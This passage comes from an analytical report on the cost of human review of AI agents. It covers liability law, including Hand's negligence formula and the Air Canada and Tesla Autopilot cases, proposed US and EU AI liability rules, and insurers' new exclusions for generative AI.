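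The amount of review required also rose steeply with the target. At a target of 85%, every system needed a clinician for more than 90% of cases. No arrangement could achieve a success rate above 90%, because that was the clinician's assumed rate. Requiring a sound investigation as well as a correct verdict raised the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, from 53% to about 70%.

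When the researchers lowered the clinician's assumed success rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%. The break-even formula implies the opposite response, since a lower catch rate makes each review less valuable. The responses differ because a hospital that must reach a fixed standard compensates for weak reviewers by sending them more cases, while a firm that only minimises its costs sends them fewer. Poor reviewers could therefore lead to more oversight where a law or contract sets the standard.

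### Work that takes many decisions

An insurance claim involves one main decision. Buying office equipment can involve a request, an order, a delivery, an invoice and a payment, and the agent may need help with any of them. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the cost of overseeing a process like this. In simplified notation, the expected cost of one case is

*aN* + (*b* − *a*)*E* + *λW*

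where *N* is the expected number of decisions in the case, *a* is the cost of a decision that the agent makes, and *b* is the cost of a decision that a person makes. *E* is the expected number of decisions that go to a person, *W* is the expected number that the agent gets wrong, and *λ* is the penalty for each of those. Sending more decisions to people raises *E* and lowers *W*. If people were always right, the cheapest policy would be to hand over a decision whenever the agent's chance of error times *λ* exceeded the extra cost of a person, which is Chow's rule again.

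They tried this on a public log of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. Their simulated agent learned from the first 80% of cases and then, in the rest, always chose the step that staff had most often taken in the same situation. It passed the decision to a person if the log had too few examples of the situation, if too much money was at stake, or if staff had varied too much in what they did next. The researchers measured this variety in bits, where two bits is equivalent to four equally common next steps. Raising the cutoff let the agent decide in less predictable situations:

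| Cutoff | Human decisions per case | Cases completed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Tightening the cutoff from 2.25 to 2 bits requires about eight extra human decisions for each additional case that comes out right. Tightening it again to 1.5 bits requires about 13. If a human decision costs $5 more than the agent's, the first step is worth taking when a botched purchase costs more than about $40, and the second when it costs more than about $63.

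The success rates are weak evidence about modern AI agents, because the simulated agent was little more than a table of past frequencies, and the researchers counted it as wrong whenever it departed from what staff had actually done, treating every human decision as right. But small amounts of oversight per step add up, so a company can hand most of the work in a process to an agent and still have people involved in nearly every case. In the log, with a cutoff of 2 bits, the agent could take 72% of the steps by itself, but only half of the cases ran from start to finish without a person. At 1.5 bits, it could take 53% of the steps and finish only 7% of the cases alone.

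### The price of checking long tasks

Checking becomes much more expensive when an agent works for days before anyone sees the result. A cost model from early 2026 estimates the increase using Hamilton's curve (with κ at 0.7) for how success falls with task length. It assumes each agent step costs $0.22, the agent takes 80 steps for every hour the task would take a person, and the person costs $150 an hour. It also assumes a reviewer spends a fifth of the task's length checking each attempt, and the firm repeats the task until an attempt succeeds.

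For every hour of task length, an attempt therefore costs $17.60 in computing and $30 in checking. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success. The first two rows below use the model's original 50% horizon of five hours. The last two use 40 hours, roughly the best models' horizon in November 2026 if Faisal's "working week" is a 50% horizon.

| Horizon | Task length | Chance of success | Computing | Checking | Total | Person doing the task |
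| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 8 hours | 38% | $369 | $629 | $998 | $1,200 |
| 5 hours | 40 hours | 5% | $13,744 | $23,427 | $37,172 | $6,000 |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | 50% | $1,408 | $2,400 | $3,808 | $6,000 |
| 40 hours | 160 hours | 16% | $17,541 | $29,900 | $47,441 | $24,000 |

Using an agent for a week-long task cost six times as much as paying a person when agents had a five-hour horizon, but it costs about a third less with a 40-hour horizon. This change came roughly a year before November 2027, the date implied by the model's assumption that horizons would double every seven months. People are still much cheaper for month-long tasks.

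Human checking is the largest cost in every row, at 63% of the total. Even if computing were free, the agent would save nothing on tasks where it succeeds less than one time in five, because the firm would have to pay for more than five reviews, each a fifth as long as the task. The 63% depends on the price of a step, and if a step costs more than about $0.38, computing becomes the larger expense. At $0.50 a step, using the agent for the 40-hour task costs $5,600, barely less than paying a person to do it.

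The model makes other strong assumptions. It assumes that reviewers catch every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless, although in practice a person could often finish the job from a good partial result. It assumes that horizons from software tasks apply to other work, which they probably don't. It also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and a firm that kept repeating a task like that would pay for reviews forever. A sensible firm would give up after a few attempts and hand the task to a person.

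The firm can also cut its costs by checking more often, which gives firms a purely financial reason not to leave an agent alone throughout a long task. If the firm splits the 40-hour task into four ten-hour pieces and checks each one, the agent succeeds at each piece 77% of the time, and the total cost falls from $3,808 to about $2,480. The reviewer's expected time also falls, from 16 hours to about ten, because a failure now wastes ten hours of the agent's work instead of 40. This works only if the task divides cleanly and somebody can tell whether each piece is good.

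In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of the run typically passed between the error and the point where the failure became visible, which supports checking early. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after an automatic restart, so someone or something has to judge whether the plan is any good.

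Firms are also tempted to skip checking when it is expensive. Suppose a firm sells the finished 40-hour task for $6,000. If it checks the work and repeats it until it is good, it makes about $2,190. If it delivers the first attempt unchecked, it spends only $704, but half of its customers get bad work. Even if it refunds all of those customers in full, it makes about $2,300 per job on average. If half of them never notice the problem, it makes about $3,800. This calculation leaves out what the firm pays for damage beyond the refund and how many customers it loses, and only those could change its decision.

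A firm that wants some protection can have a second AI agent check the first one's work. The two agents will often miss the same failures, so suppose the checker catches only 45% of them and rejects no good work. About 65% of the work the firm delivers is then good. If the checker costs almost nothing to run, the firm makes almost $3,000 a job after refunds. That is more than it makes with a human checker who never misses anything, so in this example the firm would still have its work checked, but by the AI.

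### How companies use agents

The best evidence on what firms do comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in regular use or in a pilot.

Among the 60 of these agents with data, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. At the cost model's rate of 80 steps an hour, ten steps is about seven and a half minutes of human work. GPT-5, released during the study, could already do 25-minute software tasks with 80% success, so firms were stopping their agents well before the point where the agents would usually fail. This comparison is only rough, because steps vary so much.

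Frequent stops were practical because few of these firms needed fast responses. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background. Delay therefore does little harm, which keeps the break-even error rate low. The worry about competition applies only if waiting for a person is a serious handicap, which it wasn't for most of these systems. It would be for the voice agents in the study, which have to answer at the speed of a conversation.

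The teams that used an AI model to grade their agent's answers already reviewed selectively. The model sent low-confidence answers to experts, and the teams also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can catch wrong answers that the grader rated with high confidence, which would otherwise go unreviewed.

The teams also reduced the damage an agent could do. One agent diagnosed faults in software systems but could only write reports for engineers, who made the changes themselves. Other teams tested an agent's work in a closed environment before it reached live systems. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, where a mistake does less damage. These limits reduce *L* and so raise the break-even rate, which gives a firm less reason to review what its agents do.

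The survey covers agents that reached pilot or regular use, mostly found through the researchers' own professional networks. It leaves out firms that gave an agent more freedom and abandoned it after a disaster, as well as firms that automated everything and preferred not to discuss it. The agents also ran on 2025 models. The study shows that keeping people closely involved was normal among firms with working agents at that time, but it can't show whether those firms still do so.

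Pan and colleagues suggest that frequent human intervention could last as a deliberate design principle. The teams they interviewed gave more practical reasons for it, saying that their agents were unreliable and that the agents' work was hard to check. A programmer can run a test suite in minutes, but one team whose agent handled insurance approvals for doctors learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. A better model will make fewer of those mistakes, but the team will still wait just as long to learn of the rest.

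## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The break-even calculations so far include only the firm's own losses. Premise 2 of the error-cost argument is that whoever removes the humans bears the cost of the errors. When the errors harm outsiders, this is true only if the law makes the firm pay.

Suppose the car insurer also has its agent look at photographs of a car after an accident and tell the driver whether the car is safe to drive. The agent wrongly clears 1% of cars, and each wrong answer leads on average to $4,000 of damage to somebody else's property. A handler can check an answer for $5 and, as before, catches 60% of the mistakes. Each check then prevents $24 of expected damage. But if nobody can sue the insurer, the check saves it no money, so it won't pay a handler to check.

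### Negligence and the absent bargee

The best-known test for negligence comes from a case about whether a barge owner had to keep someone aboard. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours, and so had to bear part of the loss.

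Hand put the reasoning as algebra. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the resulting loss, an owner who skips the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Economists usually read the right-hand side as the expected harm that the precaution would prevent, because having a bargee aboard doesn't help if he sleeps through the accident. For the insurer, *B* is $5 and the expected harm prevented is $24. Using the handler therefore counts as reasonable care, and an insurer without one is negligent. This is the earlier break-even condition, except that *L* now includes everyone's losses.

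An insurer that keeps the handler has a defence, because it took reasonable care. The handler will still miss four mistakes in ten, so the victims of those mistakes will bear their own losses.

Under strict liability, where taking care is no defence, the insurer keeps the handler only if that lowers the total of wages and damages. For 1,000 cars, the insurer's costs are:

| Rule | 1% wrong, with handler | 1% wrong, no handler | 0.1% wrong, with handler | 0.1% wrong, no handler |
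| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | $5,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $21,000 | $40,000 | $6,600 | $4,000 |

Negligence and strict liability both lead the insurer to keep its handler when the agent gets 1% of answers wrong, and both let it drop the handler at 0.1%. The switch comes at about one wrong answer in 480 under either rule. Replacing negligence with strict liability would therefore not save any handlers' jobs in this simple case.

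Once the handler has gone, an insurer under a negligence rule owes nothing for the one remaining mistake in 1,000, so it has little reason to look for a cheaper way of catching it. Under strict liability, it still owes $4,000. If the agent can flag the tenth of its answers that contains 80% of its mistakes, checking only those answers costs $500 and prevents $1,920 of expected damage. A strictly liable insurer will do this without being told to. Under negligence, the insurer may not do it until a victim's lawyer suggests the check and persuades a court that reasonable care required it.

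Under either rule, a second AI agent that catches 45% of the mistakes at almost no cost would move the switching point from one wrong answer in 480 to about one in 260, even if the handler still caught 60% of the remaining mistakes.

Courts rarely have figures like these, and they give some weight to what other firms in the industry do. That helps Sotala's argument that firms can widen an AI's authority a little each year without ever looking reckless. But custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found two tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios to warn them of a storm, although hardly any tug companies supplied them. A court could likewise find a whole industry careless for dismissing its reviewers, if reviewers were still cheap compared with the harm they prevented. (It could also one day fault a firm for trusting a person over a better machine.)

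### How the law rewards a human presence

Liability is one of the ways the law favors human involvement in AI decisions without requiring it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) surveys these incentives in American and European law. It defines a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, whether or not the decision requires that person's approval.

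Their main example of a liability incentive is medical diagnosis. If an algorithm suggests the wrong diagnosis and a doctor accepts it, the doctor is more likely to be liable than the developer, although the law is still uncertain. Developers therefore have a reason not to build systems that diagnose by themselves. The developer of IDx-DR, one of the few systems that do, carries malpractice insurance because of this liability risk.

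A company has the strongest incentive to leave the last decision to a human when that person works for another organisation. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an insurer gains little by blaming its own claims handler. A software developer gains much more by leaving the decision to a hospital's doctor or a customer's claims handler, because any blame then falls on the hospital or the customer.

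Developers can also use a human to avoid regulation, which Crootof and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, American software that advises a health professional can usually escape regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The team behind Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified for this exemption. The exemption depends on how the developer intends professionals to use the software, so software can qualify even if busy doctors don't review its advice in practice.

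The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar effect because it places extra duties on firms that make significant decisions "solely" by machine. Some scholars think that even token human involvement avoids those duties, but under official guidance, a reviewer who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result does not count. The rule covers only the final decision. An insurer could therefore let software score and sort every claim without human oversight, as long as a person made a real decision at the end, even if the scores largely determined what that person saw.

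Finally, involving a human can help protect a decision from legal challenge. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that the school district had violated their right to due process by rating them with an algorithm whose workings they could not examine. Crootof and colleagues argue that including a person makes such challenges harder, which gives American government agencies a strong reason to include one. Private firms have less to gain, since constitutional due process binds the government.

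All three incentives reward firms more reliably for having a human involved than for making sure that person does the job well. A handler who spends six minutes on a claim costs $5, while one who spends 20 seconds costs about 28 cents. If both give the firm the same legal protection, it will choose the cheaper review and keep the human mainly to take the blame.

The law can encourage firms to remove people from decisions. It neither requires nor forbids human approval of each high-speed stock trade, so traders automate because any human would be far too slow. Crootof and colleagues also argue that fiduciary duties can add to the pressure to automate, since managers who owe shareholders good returns have a legal reason to choose whatever performs best. The start-up founder who argued with Sotala in 2016 expected the same duties to keep directors from trusting an AI. Both could be right at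 different times, because relying on an unproven AI looks careless, but once it has a good record, paying people to duplicate its work looks wasteful. Courts often defer to directors' judgment in either case, so the threat of a lawsuit is probably weaker than the founder supposed.

### Splitting the bill between maker and user

Many AI errors have at least two possible payers, the company that made the system and the one that used it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how to divide liability between them when the user may have *automation bias*, which here means believing the AI is more accurate than it is.

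In the model, a policymaker first sets the user's share of the liability, *α*. A monopoly manufacturer then chooses how accurate to make its AI and what to charge for it. The user buys a prediction and decides how much effort to put into judging whether acting on it would help. A doctor, for instance, might get a prediction that a patient has cancer and then have to judge whether the patient would benefit from aggressive treatment. The user acts on a prediction that favors acting unless they find there is nothing to gain. Acting on a wrong prediction causes a loss *c* to an outsider.

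Let *q* be the probability that the prediction is correct, and *v* the probability that acting on a correct prediction brings a benefit. After a favorable prediction, a little more effort is worth

(1 − *q*)(1 − *v*)*c*

to society for each unit by which it raises the chance of discovering that there is no benefit. The user sees a smaller gain,

*α*(1 − *q̃*)(1 − *v*)*c*

where *q̃* is the accuracy that the user believes the AI has. Suppose an AI is 90% accurate and its user believes it is 98% accurate. A fully liable user then behaves as if errors were a fifth as common as they are, and puts in too little effort. If half of the liability moves to the manufacturer, the user sees only a tenth of the real gain from being careful.

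The main result is that full user liability is best when users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, but sharing liability with the manufacturer can be better when they overestimate it. An unbiased user who pays for all the harm takes the right amount of care and will pay extra for a more accurate AI, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to invest in accuracy. A user who overestimates the AI pays for accuracy it doesn't have, and the manufacturer responds to what the user will pay for.

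If the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy rises faster than its true accuracy, the manufacturer spends too much on accuracy. Giving the manufacturer some of the liability reduces that spending. The AI becomes less accurate, so the user checks it more carefully, which may outweigh the care lost because the user bears less of the liability. If the user's estimate rises more slowly than the true accuracy, the manufacturer spends too little, and sharing liability has an ambiguous effect. It gives the manufacturer a direct reason to reduce errors, but the manufacturer also knows that users will check a better AI less carefully and that it will pay for part of any resulting harm.

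The ambiguous case probably becomes more common as AI improves, because users' estimates of its accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If a user thinks a 90% accurate AI is 98% accurate, its actual accuracy can still rise by ten points, but the user's estimate can rise by only two. The model's advice is therefore least definite for very good systems.

Making developers pay for harm can weaken the operator's financial reason to keep a reviewer. If the agent's developer pays half of the damages for each wrong answer about a car, the handler's $5 check saves the insurer $12 instead of $24. The insurer can then drop the handler once the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 240, rather than one in 480. If the developer also makes the agent more accurate, the insurer reaches that point sooner.

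The model assumes that a person always sees the prediction, so it can't be used to determine when a firm would remove the user altogether. It also assumes a monopoly and two parties who can both afford to pay. It is purely theoretical, with no data to support it.

Obidzinski and Oytana also point out that a court judging negligence cannot set a legal minimum for a user's mental effort, because that effort is unobservable. The insurer can prove that a handler was on duty and opened the file, but can hardly prove how carefully the handler thought about it. They also doubt that courts could easily set a standard of accuracy for a fast-changing technology, or measure how much a developer had invested in meeting it. Citing earlier research, they note that errors in judging negligence often lead firms to take more care than they need to. Legal uncertainty might therefore lead firms to keep some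 reviewers after they stop being worth their wages.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Tesla's Autopilot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow applications after travel, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

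In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The operator did pay, as premise 2 requires, but the sum was tiny. If a human check cost C$1 per conversation, it would save money only if more than about one of the chatbot's conversations in 800 would otherwise lead to an award like Moffatt's, even if the reviewer caught every error. Correcting the chatbot's account of the refund policy would be much cheaper. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests how they may treat a firm that blames its software.

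*Benavides v. Tesla* involved far more money and a human who was supposed to be supervising. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that George McGee was driving a Model S with Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

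In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The driver's presence seems to have reduced the compensation Tesla owed. If the $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share, full compensation would have been about $129 million, and blaming the driver reduced Tesla's part by about $86 million. The punitive damages were larger than that saving. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had also turned down a chance to settle for $60 million and that dozens of similar cases were under way.

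Tesla has appealed, and its supporters filed briefs on July 9, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to any legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The same question arose in *The T.J. Hooper*, and an answer in Tesla's favor would make it legally safer for companies to do no more than their rivals. The Chamber's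 case page still listed the appeal as pending in the summer.

The verdict fits the model of Obidzinski and Oytana fairly well. According to Electrek, the jury heard the public claims by Elon Musk that Tesla had used for years to sell Autopilot. A company that encourages drivers to overestimate a system may also make them more willing to look away from the road to find a phone. But the verdict doesn't clearly favor keeping humans in control. Tesla could respond by making sure that drivers pay attention, or by building a car that needs no driver and accepting all of the liability when it crashes. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, and rivals may have to decide whether to copy Tesla's approach well before a case like this is resolved.

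### The law in December 2026

Most of the recent changes and proposals make it easier to sue developers, but only some also make it more expensive for an operator to remove its reviewers.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive mainly moves costs to the developer. A firm that only uses an AI system doesn't count as its manufacturer, but can become one by substantially modifying it. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it would not help a driver whose only loss was a refused insurance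 payment.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have done more to keep humans involved. It would have made suing over high-risk AI easier by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. An operator's failure to monitor a system according to its instructions would have counted as fault, so an insurer that skipped the prescribed human monitoring would have had a weaker defence in court. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, leaving such claims to the negligence law of each member state.

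Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This denies operators as well as developers the excuse that Air Canada tried, and it stops a firm from reducing its liability by taking people out of a decision. But AB 316 creates no new liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else.

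Members of Congress have also proposed putting more liability on AI developers. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three members of the House. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) described a federal minimum standard for frontier models, with safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, that states could exceed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so developers would bear the cost. Another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

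The RISE Act, a Senate bill from 2025, takes the opposite approach. According to VentureBeat, it would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models, including known failure modes, but doctors and lawyers who used the models would remain liable to their patients and clients. By the break-even formula, this would give a law firm a stronger reason to have people check AI-written briefs than the SAFE AI Act would. It would also give the developer less reason to make the briefs accurate.

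A law that makes developers pay for harm can still reward human control if the controls affect whether a court considers the product defective. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, has published a model bill for states that lists human control mechanisms among the factors courts should consider. The AI LEAD Act, another Senate proposal, might have a similar effect. In the text on Congress.wiki, a person claiming that an AI product was defectively designed would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the harm. For an agent that deleted a customer's database, an obvious alternative would be one that asked for permission first. However, a developer can add an approval step without ensuring that anyone considers the action before approving it.

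### Losses that never reach the firm

In ordinary civil cases, a victim must show that the defendant's carelessness more probably than not caused the harm. If the handler catches 60% of mistakes, anyone harmed by an unchecked answer can argue that a check would probably have prevented it. All ten victims per 1,000 answers could then win, which is why negligence costs the insurer $40,000 in the table above. If the handler catches only 40%, a $5 check still prevents $16 of expected damage, so skipping it is still negligent under Hand's formula. But no individual victim can show that the check would probably have helped, so the insurer might pay nothing. Some courts relax the requirement, particularly when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Where they don't, negligence law no longer gives the insurer a financial reason to keep reviewers who miss more than half of the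 errors.

A victim may also struggle to find out what went wrong, and liability can make firms less willing to investigate. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages frontier developers from examining and disclosing new risks in their systems. The same could apply to operators. An insurer that audits its agent's refusals may find 20,000 drivers with a good case against it, most of whom it might never have heard from otherwise.

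Contracts can move the loss after the law has assigned it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that frontier developers routinely use business contracts to pass liability to companies that can do little to test or safeguard the models. The effect on human oversight depends on who ends up with the loss. An insurer that has to cover its developer's liability as well as its own has more reason to keep a human handler. But if the insurer's own terms make customers give up their right to sue, or send every dispute to private arbitration where they can't combine their claims, the loss ends up with people who have no say in whether a handler reads the file. The institute's model bill on strict liability would cancel contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. It would also ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, but only for the claims it covers.

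Many losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit. If an insurer wrongly refuses a driver's $4,000 claim, the driver can sue for breach of contract, and the insurer is liable even if it was careful, as it would be under strict liability. But if only one wrongly refused driver in 20 contests the refusal and gets paid, a wrong refusal costs the insurer $200 on average instead of $4,000, which makes the break-even error rate 20 times as high. Class actions and extra damages for bad faith can raise that average, which is presumably why companies favour contract terms that prevent class actions.

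American law generally protects online platforms from liability for taking down legal content, so a person who loses income because YouTube wrongly removes a video usually has no claim for damages. Crootof and colleagues report that YouTube removed more than 6.1 million videos between January and March 2020, about 5.7 million of them through automated flagging. Having people make those decisions would have been enormously expensive, so YouTube would have wanted to automate them even if it had been liable for errors. But if it had owed even a few hundred dollars for each wrongful removal, it would have had a reason to pay for more human checks.

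## What insurers exclude, cover and demand

Most firms pay for their mistakes through liability insurance. If a firm's premium is the same whether or not anyone checks its AI, the risk of a lawsuit may give it little reason to keep its reviewers. An insurer that wants human review can refuse to cover firms without it, charge them more, or make it a condition of paying claims.

Suppose an accountancy firm's AI agent prepares 1,000 tax returns a year. As with the agent that judged whether cars were safe to drive, 1% of its results are wrong, each mistake causes a $4,000 loss, and a $5 check catches 60% of mistakes. Suppose also that every harmed client sues and wins, and that the liability insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

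| Insurance | Yearly cost with reviewer | Yearly cost without | The firm drops its reviewer if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same premium either way | $45,000 | $40,000 | it is free to |
| 25% discount for review | $35,000 | $40,000 | fewer than one return in 200 is wrong |
| Premium reflects the full benefit of review | $21,000 | $40,000 | fewer than one in 480 is wrong |
| No cover for AI errors | $21,000 on average | $40,000 on average | fewer than one in 480 is wrong |

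A flat premium removes the firm's financial reason to check anything, a problem economists call moral hazard. Deductibles, and higher premiums after a claim, restore some of that reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives 25% as the largest discount that cyber insurers routinely offer for excellent security. Its co-authors include people from insurers, brokers and AI developers. Even that discount doesn't reflect the full benefit of review in this example, so the firm would drop its reviewer too early.

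The current market is closest to the first row. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI but still pay for its mistakes. An insurer can't charge extra for the lack of a human reviewer if it doesn't know that the firm uses AI. So most firms' current insurance probably weakens the error-cost argument.

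### Why AI losses worry insurers

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and for AI they have very few. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London, asked its members about AI losses and got 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price. Many found the questions hard to answer because they had no claims data and often couldn't tell whether a client used AI. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that in October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, still described claims as very limited. More claims data might not help much, since claims against last year's AI agents are a poor guide to claims against this year's.

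Insurers also worry that many policyholders will claim at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. The same can happen across firms, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to figures Trout and colleagues cite.

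Selling more policies doesn't solve this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula that shows why. Let *q* be the probability of a year in which a shared fault hits everyone, *S* the average loss per policyholder in such a year, and *I* the average loss in an ordinary year. As the number of policyholders grows, the variance of the average loss falls only as far as

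*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

Suppose policyholders lose an average of $1,000 each in an ordinary year, but one year in 100 a faully model update raises this to $50,000. The expected loss is $1,490 per firm, and the standard deviation of the average loss stays above about $4,900 however many firms the insurer covers. An insurer that charges 1,000 firms $1,490 each collects about $1.5 million and owes $50 million in the bad year. With 10,000 firms, it collects about $15 million and owes $500 million.

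Human reviewers could reduce that bill, because the staff of 1,000 different firms are unlikely to all miss the same fault. If reviewers prevented 60% of the bad year's losses, the insurer would owe $20 million instead of $50 million. Insurers therefore have a reason to want reviewers, and no single policyholder shares that reason. But insurers can also protect themselves with much less work by refusing to cover AI at all.

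### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American insurers base their commercial general liability policies. In these policies, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation or invasion of privacy. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI:

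| Form | What it removes |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, all three forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition covers practically every agent built on a language model.

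Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, including forms from Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance and forms based on ISO's. But approval only allows an insurer to attach the form, and nobody has counted the policies that contain one. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in mid-2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through both general and professional liability policies. The co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately, but Testudo is a start-up that sells AI cover, so it has an interest in saying so.

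The ISO forms would hardly affect the accountancy firm, because clients who lose money through bad tax advice normally claim on its professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for those policies and for policies that protect directors and the managers of pension plans. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, the definition includes software that companies have used for years.

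Berkley's exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, to statements about AI, and to failures to notice that someone else's content came from AI. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, absolute exclusions can also remove cover for claims that a company governed its AI inadequately or breached a duty to oversee it. A firm that kept human reviewers but trained them badly could therefore be uninsured against claims about that training.

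Directors' insurers have begun to refuse cover for AI, as the start-up founder who argued with Sotala predicted. The founder expected them to refuse because management had taken itself out of the loop, but Berkley's wording would protect directors no better if they studied the AI's advice for a month before following it than if they let the AI decide.

### The same exclusion with or without a reviewer

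An insurance term gives a firm a reason to keep its human reviewers only if it treats supervised and unsupervised AI use differently. An exclusion that applies to any use of generative AI discourages firms from using AI, but it doesn't reward them for supervising it. The ISO and Berkley exclusions don't distinguish between supervised and unsupervised use, so they aren't evidence that error costs keep people in charge. *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026), from the law firm Haynes Boone, quotes another such exclusion from a real policy, for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

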